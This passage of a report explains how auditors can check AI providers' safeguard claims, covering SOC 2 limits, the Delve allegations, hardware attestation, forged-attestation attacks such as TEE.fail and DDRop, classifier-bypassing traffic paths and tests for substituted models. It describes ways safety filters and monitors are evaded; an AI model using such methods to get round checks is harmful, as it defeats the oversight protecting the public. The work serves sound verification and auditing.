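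Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud the same month the first article appeared. In August, according to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation into the China-based staff and a new third-party audit. He said Microsoft had designed the programme to comply with contracting rules but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

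In September, ProPublica reported, the department began allowing only staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud and required escorts to be technically qualified in whatever they gave access to. Providers also had to log the identities of the escort and the escorted engineer, their countries of origin, and the commands they ran. In December 2025 Congress wrote part of this into law by banning access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon did not tell ProPublica how its investigation or the audit was going, and neither appears to have produced a public report since.

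### How a SOC 2 report works

Businesses that buy cloud services usually can't see this kind of security plan. Many instead ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the provider's protections under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Like FedRAMP, a SOC 2 examination starts with a description written by the provider.

| Part of the report | Who writes it |
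|---|---|
| Opinion on the description and the controls | Auditor |
| Statement that the description is accurate | Provider's management |
| Description of the system | Provider's management |
| List of controls | Provider's management |
| Tests of those controls, with results | Auditor |

A control is any protection the provider undertakes to operate, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day. Management also chooses which criteria the audit covers: security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. None of the five covers whether an AI model gives dangerous answers. If a provider lists its safety classifier as a control, the auditor will test it, but a provider that leaves it off can still get a favourable report. Judging whether the classifier is good enough falls to the newer audits designed for frontier AI companies.

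In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026) gives this period as 6 to 12 months, although some reports cover only three. Type 2 is much closer to a test of enforcement, because a company could pass Type 1 with a filter it switched on the day before.

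Even in a Type 2 audit, the auditor usually tests a sample. Suppose 400 employees left a company during the year, and the company was late to remove access for eight of them. An auditor who checks 25 of the 400 at random will miss all eight about 59% of the time. Sampling is a reasonable way to find controls that fail often, but it can easily miss rare failures, and one late removal can be enough to let an intruder in.

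If the sample does include a late removal, the auditor records an "exception". In SOC 2 reports, an exception is a control that failed a test, whereas elsewhere on these platforms it means a user or route that a protection doesn't cover. A reader who confuses the two may wrongly conclude from "no exceptions noted" that the protection covered everyone. An auditor may also write the same phrase next to a control that nobody could test because the event that triggers it never happened.

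The auditor then gives an opinion. It is unqualified if the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects, and qualified if there is a significant problem in one area. Worse findings lead to an adverse opinion, and an auditor who can't get enough evidence declines to give one. An opinion can be unqualified even if the auditor found some exceptions, since another control may have covered the weakness. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion about one description and one list of controls. Companies often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", but the report is not a certification, as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in a Journal of Accountancy podcast.

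### A sound report on an AI product

Brackenfield, an invented company, sells medical clinics an assistant that answers patients' messages. Another company provides the underlying model and runs the safety filter. Brackenfield tells clinics that the filter screens every message. An honest and competent auditor has given Brackenfield a SOC 2 Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion and no exceptions.

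Patients can write to the assistant through a website or a phone app. Brackenfield was still trying out the app when the audit began, so management included only the website in the system description. The auditor did not test the app, and the opinion doesn't cover it. The app sends messages to the model by a different route, which its developers never connected to the filter. A clinic could discover that the audit excluded the app by checking the system description, but only if it knew that the description set the limits of the audit.

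The filter for messages from the website belongs to a supplier, the model company. A provider can have its auditor include a supplier's controls or leave them out. Brackenfield left them out, which accountants call the carve-out method. Its auditor confirmed that Brackenfield reads the model company's own SOC 2 report every year. But that report covers passwords, backups and access to servers, and the model company never listed the filter as a control. As a result, neither company's audit tested the filter, though both audits were sound.

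Brackenfield lets each clinic turn the filter off, because some need to discuss overdoses or self-harm with patients. It tells clinics to keep the filter on unless a doctor approves the change. This instruction is on its list of complementary user entity controls, the accountants' term for things customers must do for the provider's protections to work. The auditor checked that the switch works, but the audit did not cover how each clinic used it.

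Suppose that 30% of messages come through the app, and that clinics with a tenth of the website's traffic have turned the filter off. The filter screens 90% of the 70% that come through the website, or 63% of all messages. Brackenfield's claim that it screens every message is false, even though every statement in the audit report is true. Even for the 63%, the clinics' only evidence that the filter works is the model company's assurance.

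A careful buyer could find all of this by checking whether the description covers the product it uses, which suppliers the auditor left out, and what customers must do themselves. But few buyers may read that far. The former Delve client behind the allegations against the company wrote that quite a few large customers never opened its report and ticked a box instead.

### The allegations against Delve

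Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It was valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, a former client writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), accusing the company of writing auditors' conclusions for them, supplying false evidence and using audit firms that signed whatever they received.

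The main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of those. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and favourable conclusion, although the client had not yet supplied a signature or a description of its company, which an auditor needs to reach an honest conclusion about its system.

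All 259 Type 2 drafts contained the same test results. According to every draft, the auditor couldn't test how the client deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. Even if each client had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is only about 7%. Every draft also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes in staff roles. The test result for a control on cybersecurity insurance was about incidents in every draft and didn't mention insurance.

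DeepDelver also describes a public "trust page" that Delve filled in before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and exercises in recovering lost data. According to DeepDelver, the client had done neither, and the page was still inaccurate after the audit. If so, the client was publicly claiming safeguards that nobody had set up, let alone enforced.

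Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. Delve says licensed auditors independently test each client's controls and issue the final report. It describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for clients to edit, and says similar wording is normal because many clients adopt the same set of controls.

That explains the identical controls and much of the identical prose, but not the identical results, unless those were placeholders that auditors later replaced with their own. The final reports are therefore better evidence than the drafts. DeepDelver writes that the final reports matched the drafts except for the auditor's signature, but shows the comparison for only a few clients. Nobody has published the auditors' working papers, which would show what they tested.

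The leaked drafts are probably genuine. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, first told clients that human error had made a document with links to draft reports public. In April, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he instead blamed an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its "audit tracking spreadsheet". Either account would explain how the spreadsheet got out, and he did not call it a forgery in either one.

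Kaushik also apologised to customers and said Delve had fallen short of its own standards. The company removed some audit firms from its network, stopped any automation that interacted with auditors' work, and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave because trust had broken down. Analytics Drift found no formal regulatory action as of April 4, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegations by early December. The allegations remain unproven, though there is a strong case that Delve generated drafts with conclusions already in them.

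Before the accusations, an article in the Journal of Accountancy warned that firms were signing SOC reports within days or weeks, and that a firm's independence could be in doubt if the platform sending it clients promised them favourable outcomes. The AICPA already has accounting firms review one another's work. CertPro, an audit firm, reports that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of those reviews for SOC 2 from June 2026. The added oversight might catch auditors who sign identical reports, but it wouldn't help Brackenfield's clinics, whose auditor did nothing wrong.

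### Continuous evidence in FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is trying to rely less on long written plans. In March 2025 it announced FedRAMP 20x. Under this program, a provider shows that it meets a list of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, mostly with machine-readable data from its own systems. FedRAMP said it aimed to automate checks for more than 80% of its requirements.

For example, a provider could supply a file showing that all 412 staff accounts required a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, that morning, instead of just writing that all staff use one. If somebody switched off the requirement for one account in February, an annual assessor might not notice until December, or might miss it by sampling other accounts. A daily check of every account would find it the next day.

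FedRAMP tried 20x on low-impact systems first, granted the first 20x authorisations in 2025, and then began a pilot for moderate-impact systems. The authorisations are evidence that providers can produce the data and that the government will accept it. The number of failed protections the data has exposed would be a better measure of whether 20x improves security, but the authorisations don't show it. The indicators cover general cloud security, such as access, logging and recovery from failures, but not AI safety filters.

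An automated check can run every day and still test the wrong thing. In Microsoft's escort system, the accounts that entered commands belonged to screened Americans, so a program that checked every account holder's screening would have reported full compliance for as long as the practice lasted. The Pentagon's new logs are more useful because they must include the engineer directing the escort. A program could search them for a forbidden country in seconds, but it would have more trouble establishing whether the escort understood the commands.

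The same applies to data about AI filters. Larkspur's dashboard was continuous and machine-readable, but it left out the contractors' requests.

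## Proof from the hardware: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and attested audits

A SOC 2 description and FedRAMP's daily data both come from the provider, so a customer who doubts the provider has reason to doubt them too. Some processors can produce evidence that is much harder for a provider to change. These processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares a TEE to a small, encrypted computer inside a computer. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine is running.

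### How attestation works

Suppose a hospital wants to send patients' notes to an AI model on a rented server, but only if the server runs software that keeps no copies.

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to write a second program with the same one.
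2. The software creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the public key together, using a secret key held in the chip.
4. The hospital's computer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, to confirm that a genuine chip produced it.
5. The hospital's computer compares the hash with a list of approved software. If the hash is on the list, it encrypts the notes with the public key and sends them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

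A hash on the list in the last step is meaningless unless somebody has examined the program it identifies. If the provider wrote the list and no outsider has seen the programs on it, the attestation proves only that the server runs the software the provider chose.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. A model has to read a request to answer it, so Apple couldn't use the end-to-end encryption that stops it from reading iMessages. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple instead guarantees that it will use the data only to fulfil the request and delete it once it has returned the answer, and that its staff, even those who administer the servers, will never have access to the data.

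Apple points out that ordinary cloud companies struggle to keep such promises. An update might start logging requests by accident, or an engineer might copy them while fixing an outage. PCC's servers, which Apple calls nodes, therefore have no remote login or general-purpose logging. Only the kinds of log entry that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a node.

PCC differs from other platforms because the user's device checks some of Apple's safety claims before it sends a request. Apple records the hash of every production software release in a public log and can't remove an entry without detection. The device encrypts its request only to nodes whose attested software matches a release in the log. If an Apple engineer installed an unlisted version that kept copies of requests, users' devices would not send requests to the nodes running it.

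Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a node could run a listed release for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Outsiders would eventually be able to find a harmful change, and Apple couldn't hide that it had listed the release, but users' data would already have leaked.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check that the log is consistent, download the software for each release, and run it on a simulated node with a demonstration model. Apple has also published the source code of some important components, including the one that checks attestations and the one that filters logs.

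Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. It also offers up to $50,000 for reports of accidental disclosures caused by deployment or configuration errors, so it evidently doesn't assume that attestation rules out misconfigurations.

Researchers have to rely on attestation to connect a simulated node to the real machines in Apple's data centres. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, signs the software, and writes the program on the user's device that checks all this. It could in principle certify a false node to deceive its users.

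Apple relies on outsiders in two places to make this harder. A third-party observer monitors the checks on new servers before the servers enter service. Another company relays requests and hides users' IP addresses, so that Apple or an intruder can't easily steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. These arrangements help, but they depend on people and contracts as well as on the chip.

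### Private AI services from Google

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The table compares the two, using Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and Apple's documents.

| | Apple's PCC on its own hardware | Google's Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list for servers | Public log | Google's internal reference values |
| What the user's device relies on | Attestation from each node it encrypts to | A check of the first server, with Google checking those behind it |
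| What the company publishes | Hashes and the software | Hashes of the server applications |
| Who can examine the software | Anyone with a suitable Mac | Outside auditors |

Google had an outside auditor review the design, and it publishes each software hash before the software handles any traffic. But a hash alone doesn't let a researcher look for hidden logging. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release, to reduce what it called the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system". At launch, then, users had to trust Google's own check of its servers more than Apple's users had to trust Apple's.

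In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data, it requires evidence anchored in at least two pieces of hardware from independent vendors, so a forged statement from one chip shouldn't be enough to pass the check.

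Apple disclosed that the new service would reach its full protections only gradually during a preview that summer. This documented exception is vague because Apple didn't list which protections were missing at the start. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide was due later that year.

### Attaching a test result to a model

PCC uses attestation to protect privacy. Schnabl and colleagues use it to prove that a particular model took a particular safety test. Their aim is to let a developer and an auditor work together when the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. The process has three steps:

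1. **Preparation.** The developer can compress the model inside a TEE, which issues a statement linking the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE. It runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
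3. **Use.** A user sends a prompt to a TEE that has checked the model's hash against the log. The answer comes back with a statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of a TEE, and tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in compressed 4-bit form. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

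| | Compressed model in the TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but at their own prices it is about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without a TEE, and adding the TEE roughly doubles that. They expect a version built on GPUs with TEE support to cost as little as five times the normal price, though they didn't build one.

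A certificate of this kind would prevent some ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up two models' results or deploying a version that nobody tested. It would also make it much harder for a developer to send the auditor a well-behaved model and sell a different one. It wouldn't show that the questions were good or that 500 were enough. A compressed model's score also doesn't apply exactly to the original, as the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% suggests. If the developer runs its safety classifier as a separate program outside the TEE, the certificate wouldn't cover the classifier.

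### Rechecking a sample of the computation

The largest models don't fit in a single TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that avoids this problem by running the model on ordinary hardware and using a TEE only to recheck parts of the work. AFTUNE covers both fine-tuning, in which customers pay to train a model further on their own data, and the answers the model later gives.

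AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps. As the provider works, it saves the numbers entering and leaving each block and sends the customer hashes of them, which commit the provider to those numbers. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a TEE recomputes them and compares the results. The provider doesn't know in advance which blocks the customer will pick, and the customer never sees the model.

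For the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, this increased training time by 11% to 28%, and checking one block took 30 to 122 seconds. The provider also had to store roughly 180 to 300 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. By contrast, training a much smaller image model entirely inside a TEE took about 31 times as long as normal.

The odds of catching a dishonest provider depend on how much it changes. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten at random. If the provider has tampered with 100 blocks, the customer has about a 65% chance of catching it:

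1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the provider has tampered with only one block, the chance of detecting it is 1%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a clever attacker would change as few blocks as possible. But some cheating can't be confined to a few blocks. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model changes the computation throughout, so checking one block of an answer should expose it.

Rounding is also a problem because different machines give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the TEE has to allow a margin of error. When the researchers checked models' answers in bfloat16, a compact number format, the margin was wide enough for an attacker to exploit. A more precise format reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

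### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation with a valid signature and a listed hash doesn't show that the program is safe. If Apple accidentally released software that leaked users' requests, every node would correctly attest to running it, and users' devices would send it their data until somebody found the fault. A flaw of this kind put NEAR AI's confidential requests at risk, although hardware was supposed to protect them.

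An attestation can also miss a change in settings. Suppose a safety classifier reads a file that turns the blocking of dangerous requests on or off. If the hash covers the program but not the file, the attestation is the same either way. An attestation could have missed the internal flag that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for the same reason. Including the settings in the hardware's measurement fixes this, but only for settings that stay fixed afterward. Apple's PCC guide has an appendix on services whose configuration can change while the system is running, according to a copy of its contents list on ConductAtlas. A measurement taken at start-up can't record such a change, so the software must ensure that these settings can't weaken its protections.

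Traffic can also end up on a machine other than the one that produced the attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker could let a user's device verify a genuine server but make it encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

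Even without an attack, attestation can miss requests if a company has a route that bypasses the attested system. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company whose contractors bypass its classifier, moves its public gateway and classifier into a TEE and includes the settings in the hash. All 980,000 daily public requests now come with valid proof that the classifier was on. The other 20,000 still go straight from the contractors' tool to the model and produce no attestation. An auditor who checked every signature would find all 980,000 valid.

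Copying Apple's design wouldn't fix this. An iPhone won't use an unlisted node because that rule protects the iPhone's owner, whereas a classifier protects the public from the person sending the request, who may prefer a route without one. Larkspur therefore can't rely on the sender's software to require an attestation and would have to put the check on the model's side. It could encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and release the key only to machines that attest to running the classifier with blocking on. Then nobody could run that copy of the model without the classifier, whichever tool they used.

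This would be a big improvement, but Larkspur might also have an unencrypted copy of the weights on a test server, and attestation can't rule that out. An auditor with access to the company's records and network would need to find every route to every copy.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the operator can't forge an attestation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several times that somebody with access to the machine could forge one.

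Three attacks from 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek explains that the first two worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on the newer type and so affected Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such a key, an attacker could run AI software outside NVIDIA's protected GPU mode while claiming that the software was running inside it.

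*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described a device that makes a server keep using old data in place of new. The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in one brief visit. On Intel's system, the researchers used it to get their own program attested as a different, trusted program. The same month, *Mior* (2026) described an attack that can forge attestations on AMD's system using software alone.

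The chip makers consider the physical attacks outside their products' security guarantees. AMD says in its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigation for this reason. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its earlier position is unchanged. Excluding physical attacks doesn't rule out the attack in *Mior*, which needs no physical access.

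The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears remote hackers or other tenants. It is much less reassuring when the operator is the party being checked. The operator owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the rest of the server, so an auditor has to consider the attacker the makers exclude. Schnabl and colleagues counted on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out of their audits, which now looks like too strong an assumption for Intel's and AMD's hardware. Jin and colleagues set aside attacks on TEEs, the most obvious way for a dishonest provider to cheat.

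Apple's service in Google's data centres is a useful case because Google runs the machines while Apple controls the software. The service uses the Intel technology that *DDRop* later defeated. Apple had said in June that it didn't rely on that technology alone, and it requires evidence from two vendors to guard against this kind of failure. No attack on the service itself appears to have become public by early December.

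Forging an attestation still takes deliberate fraud, and probably the help of several employees. The filters at Anthropic were missing because of a setting that nobody had noticed, and a company that doesn't know about a mistake has no reason to tamper with its servers' memory to hide it. Attestation could be good at exposing that kind of mistake if it covers the relevant settings and route. An auditor who suspects fraud would also need to inspect the machines, or have someone other than the operator control access to them.

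## How an auditor can test what was enforced

An attestation covers only the machines that produce one, so it can't reveal traffic that goes elsewhere. To check a claim such as "we filter every request", an auditor first has to find out how many requests there were and how they reached the model. Auditors draw their sample from a full list, called the audit population. Some gaps in the earlier cases stayed hidden because this list was incomplete. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, for example, left out the set that contained the January break-in.

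An auditor with access to a provider's records could work in this order:

1. List every traffic path, using records that the safety team doesn't control.
2. Match the requests on each path with the safeguard's records.
3. Send harmless requests down every path that a working safeguard must block.
4. Check each exception for an owner, a reason, a substitute protection and an expiry date.

### Listing every traffic path

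An auditor can look for routes in records that other departments keep for reasons unrelated to safety, though each kind of record misses different ones. The safety team's own list is a poor starting point because it would omit any route the team had forgotten.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Paying customers, including those who come through resellers | Staff, contractors and free trials |
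| Issued keys and accounts | Everyone able to send requests | Tools that connect without a key |
| Network records | Every machine that contacts the model's servers | Copies of the model on a partner's network |
| Computing use | Work the chips did, whoever asked for it | Small routes, which normal variation can hide |

Larkspur, the invented company, doesn't bill its contractors, so their requests wouldn't appear in billing records. Network records would show their tool contacting the model's servers without going through the gateway. Records of computing use might not reveal the requests, because the contractors account for only 2% of requests and the daily total could easily vary by more than that. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically hard to account for all of a company's computing power, and expect auditors to take many claims about it on trust.

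Bills can also be wrong. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten services that resell access to several companies' models. One charged 7.6% more for GPT-4o than its own prices and usage figures implied, and another charged 62.8% more. An auditor should therefore compare several kinds of record, and either extract them directly or watch the provider's staff do it.

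### Matching requests with safeguard records

Suppose a provider billed 1,000,000 requests on one day and its classifier's log has 985,000 entries. That leaves 15,000 requests to explain. The auditor might find the following:

| Explanation | Requests | Did they bypass the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing counted some retries twice | 6,000 | No |
| Customers had a documented exemption | 5,000 | Yes, with approval |
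| The classifier timed out and the system let the requests through | 3,000 | Yes |
| A sales team's demonstration tool connected directly to the model | 1,000 | Yes |

Without the double counting, there were 994,000 requests. The classifier did not check 9,000 of them, and nobody had approved an exception for 4,000 of those, or 0.4% of all requests. The provider may not have known about the demonstration tool, but it could have known about the timeouts, since somebody had designed the system to let requests through when the classifier was slow.

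The auditor has to match individual requests by an identifier that both systems record, because comparing totals can hide missing entries. If 10,000 of the classifier's entries came from staff whose requests were never billed, only 975,000 billed requests would have an entry, leaving 25,000 to explain. The two totals could even agree exactly while thousands of requests bypassed the classifier. Classifier entries with no matching billed request may also reveal a path missing from the auditor's list.

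Each log entry should include the classifier's verdict and what the system did next. If an entry records only that the classifier ran, an auditor can't tell whether a flag had turned off blocking, as a flag did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

An auditor can test what was enforced without reading anyone's prompts. The method needs only an identifier, a time, a path, a verdict and an action, so it also works for customers whose prompts the provider doesn't store, as long as the provider keeps those five items.

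### Sending harmless test requests

A match depends on the provider's records, so the auditor should also test the safeguard directly. The provider can set its classifier to block an agreed harmless phrase, such as a random string of words. The auditor sends the phrase through every path and checks that the system blocks it and logs the block.

The model itself might refuse a dangerous question, but it wouldn't normally refuse a random string of words, so a block almost certainly comes from the classifier. This test doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a dangerous request, so that ability needs to be tested separately.

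The number of tests needed depends on how much traffic is unprotected. Let *e* be the unprotected share of the traffic that the auditor can reach. If the auditor picks a path at random for each test, in proportion to its traffic, a single test misses the gap with probability 1 − *e*. The probability that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of finding the gap, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*), which is about 3 / *e* when *e* is small.

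| Unprotected share | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

An auditor with a complete list of paths can test each one, which takes far fewer requests than random testing. Suppose a provider has 40 paths, and one that carries 0.1% of the traffic has no filter. With random testing, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding it. By sending five requests on each path, 200 in total, the auditor would be certain to find it. Faults that affect only part of a path still call for larger samples. If one in 50 equally busy servers behind a path has the wrong setting, the auditor needs 149 tests on that path for a 95% chance of reaching that server.

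These figures assume that the tests are independent. Three thousand requests from one account on one afternoon may all go through the same few servers, and they can't detect a fault that appears the following week. Auditors do better to spread the tests over accounts, regions and times, and to keep sending them after the audit. A daily test on every path would have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap within a day.

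Testing can't find an unprotected path that the auditor can't reach, however many tests the auditor runs. Suppose Larkspur's contractor tool accepts connections only from the contractors' offices. An auditor could send a million test phrases through the public gateway, see all of them blocked, and still miss the gap. In the formula, *e* is zero for the traffic the auditor can reach, even though 2% of Larkspur's total traffic is unprotected. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of paths before relying on the sampling calculation.

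### Checking the exceptions

The match and the tests will turn up traffic that bypasses a safeguard, and some of it will have permission to. Larkspur's list of exceptions might look like this once the auditor has finished it:

| Exception | Owner | Reason | Substitute protection | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity laboratory | Head of safeguards | Studies dangerous answers | Vetted staff, weekly review of transcripts | March 31 |
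| Contractors' tool | Nobody | The gateway was slow | None | None |
| Outside auditor | Head of compliance | Tests the model without filters | Access from one secured machine | End of the audit |

The auditor should check that each entry is filled in and true. If the laboratory's owner left the company in January, nobody may be reading the transcripts. If the laboratory normally sends 500 requests a day and suddenly sends 50,000, somebody may have stolen its key. On April 1 the auditor can send the test phrase from the laboratory's account to check that the filter is back on.

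### When the log itself fails

Logs can stop working without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) describes on its status page such a failure in the audit logs where its API customers can see administrative changes to their accounts, such as who created a key or added a user.

In November 2025, OpenAI split one large program into several smaller services. One of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish log entries, so it dropped the entries for the requests it handled. No alarm sounded because an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers on February 19, 2026, and deployed a fix a little over two hours after opening an incident.

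The failure affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of keys, users and projects. OpenAI began rebuilding the missing entries from other data, but it had no second record of who made each change or from which internet address, so those details are permanently lost. For six types of update, it could recover only the latest change to each item. A customer investigating a suspicious key from that winter could still confirm that the key existed, but could not find out from OpenAI's log who had created it.

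OpenAI has since added alerts for publishing errors and for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also keeping a second, separate record of who makes each change, and it advises affected customers to consult their own records for the missing period.

These logs covered account administration, not safety filters, but a classifier's log could fail in the same way. An auditor can detect such a failure by comparing the log with an independent record. In OpenAI's case, a list of working keys would have included keys whose creation was never logged. The auditor can also send regular test requests and check that each one appears in the log.

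### Testing which model a provider serves

A reseller can have working safeguards and still serve the wrong model. If it advertises one model and runs a cheaper one, the developer's safety tests don't apply to the answers customers receive. Outsiders can check for this without the reseller's help by comparing its answers with those of the genuine model.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared providers' answers with answers from published copies of the models. Their test measures how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. If answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other, the two sources are probably not running the same thing. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at under $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta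 had released. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and its endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they had not shared the work with any provider before publication.

A difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. The provider may have compressed the model to save money or added a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions that goes to the model with every request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran five models with hidden prompts ranging from a single space to a customer-service script. The 2024 test reported a difference in 10 of 15 trials, even though the models were unchanged.

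Wang and colleagues' own test has a model choose between equivalent tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and compares how often it picks each one. Hidden prompts caused only one false alarm in the same 15 trials. The test is therefore better at identifying which model is running, but not at measuring how safely that model behaves, because a hidden prompt can weaken a model's refusals.

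Other tests identify a model by different patterns in its answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from short lists of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so 50 answers to each of five questions are usually enough to tell them apart, and these cost less than five cents in total for the models they priced. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on the limits of each model's knowledge.

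A dishonest reseller can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. Wang and colleagues' test accepted a mixture in which GPT-4o-mini gave half the answers in place of GPT-4o. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this situation. The auditor runs the advertised model and scores each answer by how unlikely that model would be to write it. A provider's ordinary settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for a general shift and then counts the answers that still look out of place.

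| Test | Substitutions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Median 77.4% chance for compressed or watermarked models | 5% by design |
| *KBF* | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | 630 of 630 pairs of models | 0 of 36, or 1 of 15 with hidden prompts |
| Miao and colleagues | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four advertised models | Included in that figure |
| Mei and colleagues | At least 69% chance in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of answers swapped | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints |

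The rows aren't directly comparable, because a compressed copy of the same model is much harder to detect than a different model. Some samples are also small. By the formula used for test requests, 16 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

The newest tests can still miss a substituted model or flag the correct one. Mei and colleagues almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the advertised model running on its developer's own platform, when it gave long answers. Their method also needs a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it for closed models such as Claude. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings or instructions could trigger an alarm even when the model was correct. With GPT-6 Sol, each of the larger changes they tried triggered an alarm in every audit.

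False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers cheat, and a test catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The test will flag 35 cheating providers and about 48 honest ones. A single flag therefore justifies further investigation but not an accusation of fraud.

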